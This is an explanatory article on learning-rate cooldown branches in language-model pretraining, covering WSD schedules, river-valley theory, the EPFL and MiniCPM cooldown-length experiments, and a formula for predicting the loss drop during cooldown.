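# Short learning-rate cooldown branches as tests of what a model in training can do

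## How a learning-rate cooldown works and what a branch is meant to estimate

A cooldown branch is a copy of a partly trained language model. Developers finish the copy's training early by quickly lowering its learning rate, the number that sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. They then test the copy to get an early estimate of what the model can do, while the original continues training at the full rate. Testing the original would give a less accurate estimate, because it scores worse than its training so far would warrant.

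Pretraining is the first long stage of training a language model. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 at that position, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. After each batch of text, an algorithm called the optimizer, usually AdamW, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights roughly the opposite way. From time to time the training program saves a checkpoint, which contains the current weights and usually the optimizer's state.

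### From the cosine schedule to WSD

Developers rarely keep the learning rate the same from first step to last. For years most of them used the cosine schedule. The rate climbs during a short warmup of W steps to a peak η_max, then follows half a cosine wave down to a minimum η_min, often a tenth of the peak, at the last step S:

$$\eta(t)=\eta_{\min}+\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi(t-W)}{S-W}\right)$$

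The learning rate at every step t after the warmup depends on the last step S, so developers must fix the length of the run before it starts. Halfway through the run, the learning rate has fallen only half as far as it will by the end.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the model Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) pointed out that on a cosine run planned for 130 billion tokens, the loss at a much earlier point is higher than the loss of a model whose schedule ends at that point. An influential study of scaling by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had used one schedule length for all its models, which made short training look less effective than it is. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this contributed to the mistaken advice that developers should enlarge their models faster than their datasets.

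A fair comparison of training lengths therefore seemed to need a new run from scratch for each length. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) avoided this for image models by holding the learning rate constant, or letting it fall slowly, and adding cooldowns after about 200,000, 400,000 and 500,000 steps of a single run. A linear decline was still preferable when the length was known in advance, but the alternatives came reasonably close.

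The name now in use comes from Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, who divided the training of small language models into warmup, stable phase and decay, or WSD for short:

$$\eta(t)=\begin{cases}\eta_{\max}\,\dfrac{t}{W} & t<W\\[2mm] \eta_{\max} & W\le t\le T\\[1mm] \eta_{\max}\,f\!\left(\dfrac{t-T}{S-T}\right) & T<t\le S\end{cases}$$

T is the step at which the cooldown starts. The function f falls from 1 to 0, or to a small value such as 0.1, during the cooldown. With f(u) = 1 − u the decline is linear, while f(u) = 1 − √u drops faster at first. S now appears only in the third line. Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) observe in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* that nobody has to choose S before the cooldown begins, and that the cooldown can begin anywhere in the stable phase. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists WSD as the new standard for large-scale pretraining.

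*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the report on a Tamil language model with 2.5 billion parameters, gives a complete schedule. Each step covered 524,288 tokens. The learning rate rose to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps and stayed there until step 82,970, after 43.5 billion tokens. It then fell linearly to 0.00003 over another 12,398 steps and 6.5 billion tokens. In the formula, W is 2,000, T is 82,970, S is 95,368, and f stops at 0.1. The stable phase took 130.1 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and the cooldown took 17.6 hours. If the team had wanted a reading at step 40,000, after 21 billion tokens, they could have copied that checkpoint and cooled the copy over about 6,000 steps, which would have taken eight or nine hours on the same machine.

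### Why a raw checkpoint looks weaker than it is

In a WSD run, the loss falls slowly during the stable phase and then steeply once the cooldown starts. Yet when Hu and colleagues tracked the weights of a model with 2.4 billion parameters, they saw large movements before the cooldown and much smaller ones during it.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this with what they call the river valley. Each possible setting of the weights is a point on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground there. The ground forms a deep valley with steep sides, and a river runs gently downhill along the bottom. Lasting progress means getting further downstream. At a high learning rate the steps are long, and they contain random errors because each batch is only a sample of the data. The weights bounce between the hillsides, some way above the river,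 while still drifting downstream. When the rate falls, the bounces shrink and the weights settle near the river, so the loss then indicates how far downstream they had already come.

The simplest example in the paper has two weights and the loss L(x, y) = γx²/2 − y, where y runs along the river and x runs across it. A step at learning rate η increases y by η regardless of x, so k steps increase it by ηk. Noise pushes x away from the valley floor and the slope pulls it back, which keeps the loss above the floor by an average amount proportional to η and to the variance of the noise. Cutting the rate to a tenth removes about nine tenths of this excess loss, but it also slows progress along the river to a tenth of its earlier speed. This tradeoff makes it appealing to keep the rate high for as long as possible and lower it only near the end.

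Wen and colleagues prove that a similar split holds for valleys with many weights, where expected loss is roughly the height of the river plus a hill term proportional to the current learning rate. The loss of a raw checkpoint, meaning one tested without a cooldown, includes the full hill term. Two raw checkpoints from the same stable phase have about the same hill term, so their losses can fairly be compared with each other, but not with the loss of a cooled model. The proof assumes a straight river and a simpler optimizer than AdamW, so it supports an analogy to real language models but does not guarantee that the result holds for them.

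The analogy can be tested, however, by mixing the weights of two checkpoints A and B as (1 − α)A + αB and measuring the loss as α goes from 0 to 1. Wen and colleagues did this with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens of a constant-rate run, the loss dipped and then rose, as it would on a line between opposite hillsides. They also cooled the 20-billion-token checkpoint over 5 billion tokens, and the loss fell smoothly along the line from the start to the end of that cooldown. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same smooth fall. Belloni and colleagues later reproduced both curves with a 160-million-parameter language model and a tiny image classifier. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*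 (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) added maps of the loss landscape during cooldown that fit the analogy.

Because the line has no ridge, it is reasonable to treat a cooled branch as a settled version of its checkpoint. A ridge would have suggested that the cooldown moves the model to a different solution. The branch is still slightly more trained than its checkpoint, since it has also been trained on the cooldown's tokens and, in Wen and colleagues' theory, has moved a little further downstream.

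A cooldown may not lower loss evenly across what a model knows. Wen and colleagues suspect that near-certain tokens, such as those that complete a fact, shape the river, while tokens with many plausible alternatives shape the hillsides. They trained a GPT-2 model on invented sentences that name a resident of a city. Nearly everyone had the same name in some cities, while names varied in others. The cooldown helped more where names varied, with a rank correlation of 0.388 between a city's uncertainty and the extra fall in loss. For the near-certain cities, the cooled model was slightly worse than one kept at the constant rate. If large models behave the same way, a raw checkpoint would understate recall of fixed facts less than other abilities, but one toy dataset is too little evidence for correcting test scores.

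Another explanation, from convex optimization, does not require a valley. Schaipp and colleagues (2025), whose work Belloni and colleagues discuss, noticed that a bound from this theory of simple bowl-shaped losses has nearly the same shape as the loss curve of a real language model under WSD. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reconciles the two accounts by treating the convex case as a long, narrow valley. Theorists also continue to develop the river-valley account, as in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026). The choice between the accounts hardly matters for testing checkpoints, because under both, part of a raw checkpoint's loss comes from the learning rate at the moment of saving and should shrink as the rate falls.

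### Making a branch

In practice the procedure goes like this.

1. Pick a checkpoint from the stable phase. It need not be the latest, because a cooldown can start from an old checkpoint long after the main run has moved on. It should not come just after a sudden jump in the loss. In one of Wen and colleagues' runs, a cooldown that began right after such a spike ended with a validation loss about 0.02 higher. They advise waiting until the loss has recovered, or going back to a checkpoint from before the spike.
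2. Copy the weights and the optimizer's state. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to size its steps. A branch without them would start with badly scaled steps.
3. Choose the cooldown's length, shape and data. Lengths between 5 and 20 per cent of the total steps are common. The data can be the same mixture as before, which keeps the comparison clean, or a selected one, which may add skills that the checkpoint did not have. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes a plain case: cooldowns of 5,000, 10,000 and 10,000 steps after 80,000, 120,000 and 170,000 steps, all on the data of the stable phase.
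4. Train the copy while its learning rate falls to zero or near it.
5. Test it. For skills that depend on following instructions or using tools, this may require some post-training first, since a model fresh from pretraining mostly just continues text.
6. Discard the branch, or store it, and let the main run continue from its own uncooled weights. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from a Japanese project, describes this arrangement in production: the team lowered the rate only on the branch, so the main run could carry on unchanged.

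Because the branches share one stable phase, they take fewer training steps in total than separate runs. Wen and colleagues give the example of three models trained to 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 steps, each with a cooldown over the last tenth. Branching produces all three in 53,750 steps, compared with 87,500 for three runs from scratch.

Wen and colleagues also propose a variant, WSD-S, that drops the sixth step. It raises the learning rate again and continues training from the cooled model, so the tokens used in the cooldown are not wasted. This suits a developer who wants several good models from one run. Its drawback for testing is that every test changes the main run, which a separate branch would avoid.

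### Three targets for one score

Suppose the branch scores 30 per cent on a test. Whether that score is a good estimate depends on what it is meant to estimate, and people use branches to estimate at least three different things.

One quantity a branch can estimate is the score of a same-budget model, meaning one trained from scratch with a schedule planned to end at the number of tokens the branch has seen. Researchers who compare architectures or training lengths want this number, and it is the target with the most direct evidence. Hu and colleagues cooled checkpoints of a 36-million-parameter model and reached a loss equal to or lower than that of a cosine run of the same length. They then went back to the model before its cooldown, trained it further at the high learning rate, cooled it again, and matched the longer cosine run as well. This match assumes that the cooldown uses ordinary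 data. With a richer mixture in the cooldown, the branch could do better than a same-budget model that never saw that mixture.

A developer planning a release, or wondering whether the model will cross some danger threshold, cares more about the finished model, which will have been trained on all the data and gone through its own cooldown and post-training. A branch can miss much of this training. After their first 6.3 trillion tokens, the LLM-jp-4 models were trained on another 4.2 trillion from a mixture with more mathematics and code, then went through mid-training on a large collection of instructions and responses. A branch from the first phase includes none of that later training, so estimating the finished model's score requires a forecast as well as the branch's measured score. The finished model will usually score higher, but post-training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests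 could push its score on a test of hazardous knowledge below the branch's.

The remaining target is the best performance anyone could get from the current checkpoint. It matters if somebody might steal the weights, or if staff already use the model internally. Besides running a cooldown, a determined user could fine-tune the model on examples of the task, apply reinforcement learning, give it tools, and let it try many times. The branch score is a lower bound on this target, because a cooldown followed by a test is one of the methods available to such a user. Nobody can measure the maximum, since someone may always find a better method.

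In an invented example, a developer plans a run of 10 trillion tokens, copies the checkpoint at 3.6 trillion, trains the copy on another 0.4 trillion while lowering its learning rate, and tests it on a set of software tasks. The example also assumes that all the other scores are known, which would never be possible in reality.

| What is measured | Score | Branch score minus this score |
|---|---|---|
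| Raw checkpoint at 3.6 trillion tokens | 22% | +8 points |
| Cooldown branch at 4.0 trillion tokens | 30% | – |
| Same-budget model, 4.0 trillion tokens from scratch | 30% | 0 |
| The most anyone could draw out of the checkpoint | 44% | −14 points |
| Finished model, 10 trillion tokens and post-training | 58% | −28 points |

Here, the cooldown closed the 8-point cooldown gap, and the branch exactly matched the same-budget model. But a developer who had decided to tighten security once the model could reach 40 per cent would see the branch score 30 per cent and wait, even though a capable thief could already use the weights to score 44 per cent. A longer or better-shaped cooldown would not have fixed this, because the missing 14 points come from fine-tuning, tools and repeated attempts.

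## The EPFL experiments on how long a cooldown must be

A branch can stand in for a model trained on the same budget only if its cooldown is long enough, but each cooldown step uses compute that could have gone to the main run. The usual rule of thumb is a cooldown lasting a fifth of the branch's total steps. It comes from experiments that Hägele and colleagues ran at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and published in 2024 as *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*.

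### Where the 20 per cent comes from

The team made most of their comparisons on models with 124 million and 210 million parameters, trained on a mixture of web text, code and papers at about 100,000 tokens per step. They first trained the 210-million-parameter model with a cosine schedule and with a constant rate followed by a linear cooldown over the last 20 per cent of steps, trying several peak learning rates for each. The best runs with each schedule ended at almost the same loss for every training length, and the best constant rate was about half the best cosine peak.

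They then varied the length of the cooldown. With 124 million parameters, the cooled model did better than the cosine model once the cooldown took up between 10 and 20 per cent of all steps. Beyond about 20 per cent, the gains levelled off. For the larger model, the curve of final loss against cooldown length was U-shaped, so a cooldown that filled most of the run ended at a slightly higher loss than a moderate one.

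In fairly short runs, returns diminished once the cooldown passed 20 per cent of training, but a longer run needed a smaller share. When Hägele and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, a cooldown of 10,000 steps, 5 per cent of the run, almost matched a cosine schedule.

The EPFL team's scaling experiment gives the most direct evidence that a branch can replace a same-budget model. The team took eight model sizes, from 33 million to 360 million parameters, and trained each from scratch to three different lengths with a cosine schedule. They also trained each size once at a constant rate and cooled three checkpoints from that run, using 20 per cent cooldowns. The 24 pairs of final losses agreed almost perfectly, and the branches took about half the compute. The team estimated that 10 per cent cooldowns would have cut the compute for the Chinchilla model suite from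 5.59 × 10²³ to 2.36 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Averaging recent weights instead of cooling down recovered only part of the drop in loss.

Loss is only a proxy for what a model can do, so Hägele and colleagues also trained a model with 1 billion parameters and scored it on eight common benchmarks. One set of runs used 100 billion tokens and another used 460 billion. The table gives the average score, in per cent, for the two cooldown shapes they compared most closely. The variable u runs from 0 to 1 over the cooldown.

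| Training tokens | Length of cooldown | Linear, 1 − u | Square root, 1 − √u | Cosine run of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 20% | 46.20 | 46.23 | 46.26 |
| 460 billion | 5% | 47.84 | 47.91 | 48.03 |
| 460 billion | 10% | 47.98 | not run | 48.03 |
| 460 billion | 20% | 47.92 | not run | 48.03 |

None of these differences means much, because the team cut the larger benchmarks to 1,000 questions each, which leaves a standard error of about 1.6 points on a single score near 50 per cent. A further cosine run on 100 billion tokens, with a learning rate that fell to zero instead of to a tenth of the peak, shows how far an average can move. It scored 45.88, the lowest of its group. The team suspected that the model had stopped improving too early, but the learning rate also fell to zero in the cosine run on 460 billion tokens, which had the highest average in its group.

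In the table, a 5 per cent cooldown, about 11,000 steps here, gave benchmark scores as good as those from a cooldown four times as long. The table is weaker evidence about hard tests, because these models scored only about 31 per cent on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

The benchmarks also responded differently to the cooldown. In the 100-billion-token run, the cooldown began at 80 billion tokens. Scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending to an everyday scene, turned upward at that point, much as the loss turned downward. Scores on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, showed no clear jump. The cooldown gap in loss therefore can't be converted into a number of points to add to a raw checkpoint's score on every test.

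The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters and used Meta's Llama 3 architecture. The run with a cooldown again matched the run with a cosine schedule, but each lasted only 20,000 steps and 12 billion tokens, so we can conclude little from them about a model trained on trillions.

### A share of training or a number of steps

The 200,000-step run raises the question of whether a cooldown has to be a fixed share of training or only has to contain enough steps for the weights to settle. A fixed share would make branches take more compute as the main run goes on, while a fixed number of steps would keep the compute per branch constant. Hägele and colleagues lean towards the second view. They found that the share needed to match cosine fell as training got longer, and concluded that less than 20 per cent can be enough for a long run if the cooldown contains enough steps.

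Suppose a checkpoint from a frontier-sized run has seen 8 trillion tokens and each training step covers 16 million.

| Rule for the cooldown | Tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the branch's total | 2,000 billion | 125,000 |
| 10% of the branch's total | 889 billion | 56,000 |
| 5% of the branch's total | 421 billion | 26,000 |
| 10,000 steps | 160 billion | 10,000 |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion | about 60 |

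The last two rows both describe the short cooldown in the EPFL run, which lasted 10,000 steps, or about 1 billion tokens. A larger batch covers the same number of tokens in fewer steps, and with a large enough batch, 1 billion tokens would take only sixty steps. That seems far too few for the weights to settle, so it is more plausible to measure the minimum cooldown in steps than in tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for this. Its shortest cooldown had about as many steps as the one in the small run but 23 times as many tokens, and nobody tested whether a shorter one would have failed.

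The choice of cooldown rule determines whether regular tests are practical for a developer. Eight branches, one at each trillion tokens from 1 to 8, would need 9 trillion tokens of cooldown under the 20 per cent rule, which is more than the 8 trillion the main run had used by then. With 10,000 steps per branch, they would need 1.28 trillion in total.

Experiments from MiniCPM, the project that gave WSD its name, don't settle whether a cooldown must be a fixed share of training or a fixed number of tokens either. Hu and colleagues cooled a 36-million-parameter model from three checkpoints, at 40, 60 and 80 tokens per parameter. At all three, a cooldown of 10 per cent of the tokens was enough for the best result and one of 2.5 per cent fell short. These results fit a fixed share, but they also fit a fixed requirement of 3 tokens per parameter, because 10 per cent of the shortest run is 4 tokens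 per parameter and 2.5 per cent of the longest is 2. Separating the two rules would require cooling checkpoints whose ages differ by a factor of ten or more, with several cooldown lengths at each. The LLM-jp-4 team has since compared cooldown lengths on a production run.

### The shape of the decline

Cooldowns of the same length can also follow different curves. The square-root shape, 1 − √u, where u is the fraction of the cooldown completed, halves the learning rate in the first quarter of the cooldown, while a linear decline reduces it by only a quarter. Hägele and colleagues found that the square-root shape gave a lower loss than the linear shape at every length and learning rate they tried, and that the gap grew with longer training. On benchmarks, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.03 points higher with the square-root shape at 100 billion tokens and 0.07 points higher at 460 billion,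 differences too small to notice in a capability test.

The reason for the better loss was unclear until Dremov and colleagues, also at EPFL, took it up the following year. They trained one 210-million-parameter model for 26,400 steps and reused that checkpoint throughout, cooling copies of it until step 33,000. For each shape they cooled nine copies on the same data in nine different orders. They also made a better reference model, m*, by averaging the weights of copies that had cooled for much longer. If m_i is a single cooled copy, m̄ the average of the nine copies' weights and L the loss, the shortfall of a typical copy splits into two parts:

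$$\text{mean of }L(m_i)-L(m^*)=\underbrace{L(\bar m)-L(m^*)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\text{mean of }L(m_i)-L(\bar m)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is the loss that remains after averaging out the random effects of data order, and variance is the extra loss those effects cause in a single copy of the model. A cooldown shape that keeps the learning rate high for most of the cooldown gives low bias, because the model continues to make real progress, but high variance, because the copies end up far apart. Dropping the rate early gives high bias and low variance.

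The best shapes balanced the two. They included the square-root curve and a straight line that starts with a sudden drop to 70 per cent of the stable rate, which did slightly better. Over the cooldown, both average about a third of the stable rate (33 per cent for the curve and 35 for the line), so the square root itself seems to have no special advantage.

Dremov and colleagues found that the optimizer's settings mattered about as much as the cooldown's shape. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares, and β₁ and β₂ respectively set how quickly old values lose weight in them. With the usual β₂ of 0.95, a squared gradient loses half its weight after about 14 steps. When the team made old values last roughly three times as long in both averages during the cooldown, the worst shape reached almost the same loss as the best shape did under the usual settings. Raising β₂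 alone also helped consistently.

The square-root cooldown performed slightly worse when the optimizer state was reset at its start. A branch started from a checkpoint without its optimizer state is therefore usable, though not ideal, at least at this scale.

The EPFL researchers also tested whether several short cooldowns can replace a longer run. They cooled the same checkpoint four times, each on a separate portion of data, and averaged the resulting weights. For every cooldown shape, the averaged model performed better than the individual branches, but worse than one longer run with the same total compute and data.

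These results are for loss in models of at most 210 million parameters, and Dremov and colleagues did not test downstream skills. A developer tracking a model's abilities over time should keep the cooldown recipe fixed, because if the shape or β₂ differs between two branches, part of the difference in their scores will come from the cooldown.

### Ten per cent or twenty

Hu and colleagues' 10 per cent and the EPFL team's 20 per cent are closer than they look. In the EPFL runs, the cooled models matched the cosine schedule somewhere between the two figures, and near 20 per cent they had little left to gain.

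A more recent result seems to contradict MiniCPM outright. *IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026), which describes a recipe for training a small language model on little data, tested different cooldown lengths on a 70-million-parameter model trained for 9,000 steps. All the cooldowns had the square-root shape.

| Schedule | Final training loss |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 3.125 |
| Constant rate, no cooldown | 3.188 |
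| 10% cooldown | 3.234 |
| 20% cooldown | 3.125 |
| 30% cooldown | 3.172 |

Grigorev concluded that the length of the cooldown is critical, and that 10 per cent leaves the model undertrained while 30 per cent is perhaps too long. A cooldown of 900 steps may well be too short, especially if the number of steps matters rather than the percentage. A short cooldown could explain a smaller benefit, but not why the model ended up 0.046 worse than one that never cooled, since in the EPFL and MiniCPM experiments the loss dropped as soon as the learning rate did.

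Noise is the more likely explanation. Grigorev reports one run per schedule and gives the loss on training data, which varies from batch to batch. The losses were probably also recorded coarsely, because all five figures are rounded multiples of 1/64, the gap between neighbouring numbers around 3 in bfloat16, the 16-bit format he used in training. Rounding alone would shift a figure by less than 0.01. But if some other source of error can produce a gap of 0.046 in the wrong direction, it could also have made the 20 per cent run match cosine to three decimals. The ablation therefore gives little reason to reject 10 per cent or to trust 20 per cent.

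### Why theory favours a longer cooldown

Optimization theory gives a different answer from both rules of thumb. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, studied a mathematical guarantee for plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer than AdamW, on convex losses. The guarantee limits how far the loss after the last step can lie above the minimum. Let T be the number of steps, D the distance from the starting weights to the best ones and G the size of the gradients. For a constant rate, tuned as well as possible, the limit is

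$$\frac{DG}{\sqrt{T}}\sqrt{1+H_{T-1}},\qquad H_{T-1}=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{T-1}$$

The sum H grows like the logarithm of T, so a constant learning rate falls further behind the ideal 1/√T as training continues. Schaipp and colleagues prove that a linear cooldown over any fixed share of the run removes this logarithm.

For a run of 100,000 steps, their formulas give a limit of about 3.6 times DG/√T with no cooldown, 2.7 times with a 20 per cent cooldown, and 2.0 times when the learning rate declines linearly throughout. In this theory, the best cooldown therefore lasts the whole run, provided each schedule uses its own best learning rate. If the learning rate stays fixed and only the cooldown's length changes, a shorter cooldown can do better, which gives the U-shaped curve that Hägele and colleagues had measured. In real training runs, Schaipp and colleagues saw the U at low learning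 rates, but at a high enough rate the loss kept falling as the cooldown got longer.

Colomban, Bach and Schaipp (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features*. They studied a narrower problem than the convex bound covers, fitting a linear model to noisy data, because they could solve it exactly. When the learning rate is tuned, the excess loss shrinks as a power of T. The power is the same for any fixed share of cooldown, however small, and worse for a constant rate. They call the choice of cooldown length a second-order effect, since it changes only the constant multiplying that power. The constant is lowest when the rate declines throughout training.

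Their solution also bears on the choice between a share and a number of steps. Write γ for the stable learning rate and c for the share of the run spent cooling down. In one of the two cases they analyse, the noise left at the end is approximately

$$V\approx K\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{cT}}$$

where K depends only on the data. Since cT is the number of cooldown steps, the leftover noise depends on that number and not on the length of the run before it. Four times as many steps halve it. The rest of the excess loss, from progress not yet made, keeps shrinking as the run gets longer, so a fixed amount of leftover noise would slowly come to dominate. On this account the required number of steps does grow with the run, though perhaps less than in proportion. Colomban and colleagues proved the formula for a fixed share, and stretching it to a share that shrinks is an extrapolation. They also warn that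 their approximations may need more than 100,000 steps to become accurate, and that real networks are neither linear nor trained with plain gradient descent.

A branch can do very little about this, because it inherits its learning rate from the main run. That rate was chosen to suit the main run's own plan and can't be raised afterwards for a test. Colomban and colleagues cite measurements on small Llama-style models in which a decline over the entire run worked best at about twice the stable rate that suited a 20 per cent cooldown. The best rate also depends on the length of the run, T. In the convex theory it falls as 1/√T, so a separate model trained for a quarter as long as the main run would need twice the main run's rate. An early branch is therefore likely to do a little worse than the best model anyone could have trained on the same number of tokens.

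In practice the shortfall looks small, certainly smaller than the ratio of 2.7 to 2.0 in the worst-case limits. The EPFL team's 20 per cent cooldowns matched well-tuned cosine runs, and Hägele and colleagues found that a long linear decline beat cosine only slightly. A threshold test that relies on a short branch will tend to understate what the same-budget model can do.

### Rankings before and after a cooldown

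Many uses of a branch require only the ranking of runs, not their exact performance. A team choosing between two data mixtures, for example, may not need a cooldown to see which run is ahead. Topollai and Choromanska (2026) tested this as a side question in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, which is mainly about how long warmup should last. They had compared warmup lengths on runs without a cooldown, so they needed to know whether a cooldown would change the ranking.

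The EPFL researchers used training runs of a 100-million-parameter model at six peak learning rates, with up to five warmup lengths for each rate. They branched the runs after 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps and cooled each branch linearly to zero over 5,000 steps. In total, 128 branches finished. For each peak rate and branching point, they ranked the warmup lengths by validation loss just before the cooldown and again at its end.

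| Branching point (steps) | Pairs in the same order afterwards | Peak rates with the same best warmup | Largest loss from choosing before the cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 0.0000 |
| 16,000 | 27 of 31 | 3 of 6 | 0.0047 |
| 32,000 | 50 of 56 | 4 of 6 | 0.0088 |
| 64,000 | 49 of 56 | 4 of 6 | 0.0028 |
| 128,000 | 57 of 60 | 5 of 6 | 0.0001 |

Altogether, 202 of 223 pairs of runs (91 per cent) kept their order after the cooldown, and the best warmup stayed the best in 22 of 30 cases. The run that was best before the cooldown always finished within 0.009 of the lowest final loss, so the reversals were mostly between runs that were nearly tied.

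Where the winner changed, at the middle branching points and the higher learning rates, the cooldown favoured a longer warmup. A researcher who relied on raw checkpoints alone would therefore lean slightly towards warmups that are too short. The experiment used a single random seed and ranked runs by loss, so the order of benchmark scores could be less stable.

The rankings probably held up so well because Topollai and Choromanska only compared runs with the same peak learning rate, so the part of the loss that comes from the learning rate should roughly cancel. It would not cancel between runs with different rates. The run with the lower rate would look better before the cooldown just because its weights bounce around less, so comparing learning rates still requires a cooldown.

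Hägele and colleagues cite two other groups who found the best ratio of training tokens to parameters using runs with a constant learning rate and no cooldown. Those runs gave the right ratio but understated how good the models were, especially on downstream tasks.

How much cooldown a developer needs therefore depends on what the developer wants to find out. When choosing between two runs at the same learning rate, a developer can often rank the raw checkpoints and run cooldowns only when the results are close, because the error from skipping the cooldown is similar in both runs. When checking whether a model has passed 40 per cent on a test of dangerous skills, the developer has no second run to cancel the error, so a short cooldown leaves the score too low by whatever gain a longer one would have added.

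## A formula that predicts the cooldown drop from the loss curve

A developer who has run only a short cooldown, or none, can estimate the rest of the drop in loss from a formula. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed one that gives the loss on held-out text at any step s from the learning rates up to that step:

$$L(s)=L_0+A\,S_1^{-\alpha}-C\,S_2$$

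$$S_1=\eta_1+\eta_2+\dots+\eta_s,\qquad S_2=\sum_{k=1}^{s}\delta_k\left(1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots+\lambda^{s-k}\right)$$

Here η_i is the learning rate at step i, and δ_k = η_{k−1} − η_k is how much the rate falls at step k. S₁ is the sum of the learning rates so far, a rough measure of how far training has moved the weights. L₀ is the loss that endless training at a constant rate would approach, and A and α set how fast the loss approaches it. S₂ grows whenever the learning rate falls, and C converts it into a reduction in loss. In the river-valley picture, S₁ corresponds to the distance downstream and S₂ to how far the weights have settled towards the river.

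The powers of λ in S₂ spread the benefit of each learning-rate cut over later steps. If the rate falls once by δ, S₂ grows by δ at that step, λδ at the next, λ²δ at the one after, and so on, for a total of δ(1 − λʲ)/(1 − λ) after j steps. Tissue and colleagues set λ to 0.999 in all their experiments, so the total approaches 1,000δ and gets halfway there in about 700 steps. They added this delay because when they lowered the rate and then raised it again during training, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate began to rise.

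### A worked prediction

Tissue and colleagues fitted the formula to a model with 594 million parameters, trained on 4 million tokens per step with a peak rate of 0.0002. They used two runs of 20,000 steps, one at a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule, and obtained

$$L=2.628+0.429\,S_1^{-0.550}-0.411\,S_2$$

Suppose a developer has 50,000 steps for this model and wants to know how many of them to spend on a linear cooldown to zero. The constants are the fitted ones, but the scenario is invented and the losses below are calculated, not measured. For a cooldown of n steps, S₁ is about 0.0002 × (50,000 − n/2), because the rate averages half its peak during the cooldown. Adding up the cuts gives

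$$S_2=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{1-\lambda}\left[1-\frac{\lambda\,(1-\lambda^{n})}{(1-\lambda)\,n}\right]$$

With a 10 per cent cooldown, n is 5,000, S₁ is 9.5 and S₂ is 0.160. The predicted loss is 2.628 + 0.124 − 0.066 = 2.686.

| Cooldown, share of 50,000 steps | Steps | A·S₁^(−α) | C·S₂ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.121 | 0 | 2.749 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 2.699 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 0.124 | 0.066 | 2.686 |
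| 20% | 10,000 | 0.128 | 0.074 | 2.682 |
| 40% | 20,000 | 0.137 | 0.078 | 2.687 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 0.177 | 0.081 | 2.724 |

Lengthening the cooldown helps less and less because C·S₂ is bounded. The rate can only fall from 0.0002 to zero, which limits the term to 0.411 × 0.0002 × 1,000, or 0.082. A 5,000-step cooldown reaches 80 per cent of that maximum, and doubling its length raises this only to 90 per cent. Each step at a reduced rate also adds less to S₁ than a step at the full rate. Once the cooldown takes up more than 20 per cent of the run, the smaller S₁ raises the predicted loss by more than the larger S₂ lowers it.

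A branch starts from a fixed checkpoint, so a longer cooldown means more training. At step 40,000, the raw loss would be 2.765. Cooldowns from there that make up 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the branch's total steps give losses of 2.715, 2.697 and 2.682. A developer who had run only the 5 per cent cooldown would therefore expect a 20 per cent cooldown to lower the loss by a further 0.033, partly because of the extra data.

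The formula also helps determine whether a cooldown should last for a share of training or a fixed number of steps. C·S₂ depends on the number of cooldown steps, not the length of the run before them. The best cooldown length still grows with the run, because giving up a step at the full rate raises the loss less late in training. With these constants, the lowest loss comes from a cooldown of about 20 per cent in a run of 50,000 steps and about 13 per cent in one of 500,000. That agrees with the EPFL finding that longer runs need smaller shares. But the step counts depend on a λ chosen by hand. If λ were 0.99, a cooldown would reach 90 per cent of the maximum drop in 1,000 steps instead of 10,000. Tissue and colleagues advise other developers to try different values on their own runs.

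### Tests on schedules outside the fit

Tissue and colleagues used the constants in the example, which came from runs of 20,000 steps, to predict full loss curves of 60,000 steps under several other schedules, including WSD and one whose rate repeatedly rose and fell. The mean error was about 0.2 per cent, or 0.005 at a loss of 2.7. In the table, the losses for 10 and 20 per cent cooldowns differ by 0.004, less than this error. The formula can therefore show that both beat 5 per cent, but it can't reliably show which of the two is better unless its errors for them happen to be similar.

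Their largest forecast was for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They fitted the formula on runs of 30,000 steps and closely predicted the cooldown of a WSD run more than ten times as long, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They also fitted it to the published loss curve of BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model. This is weaker evidence because fitting a finished curve only shows that the formula can match its shape.

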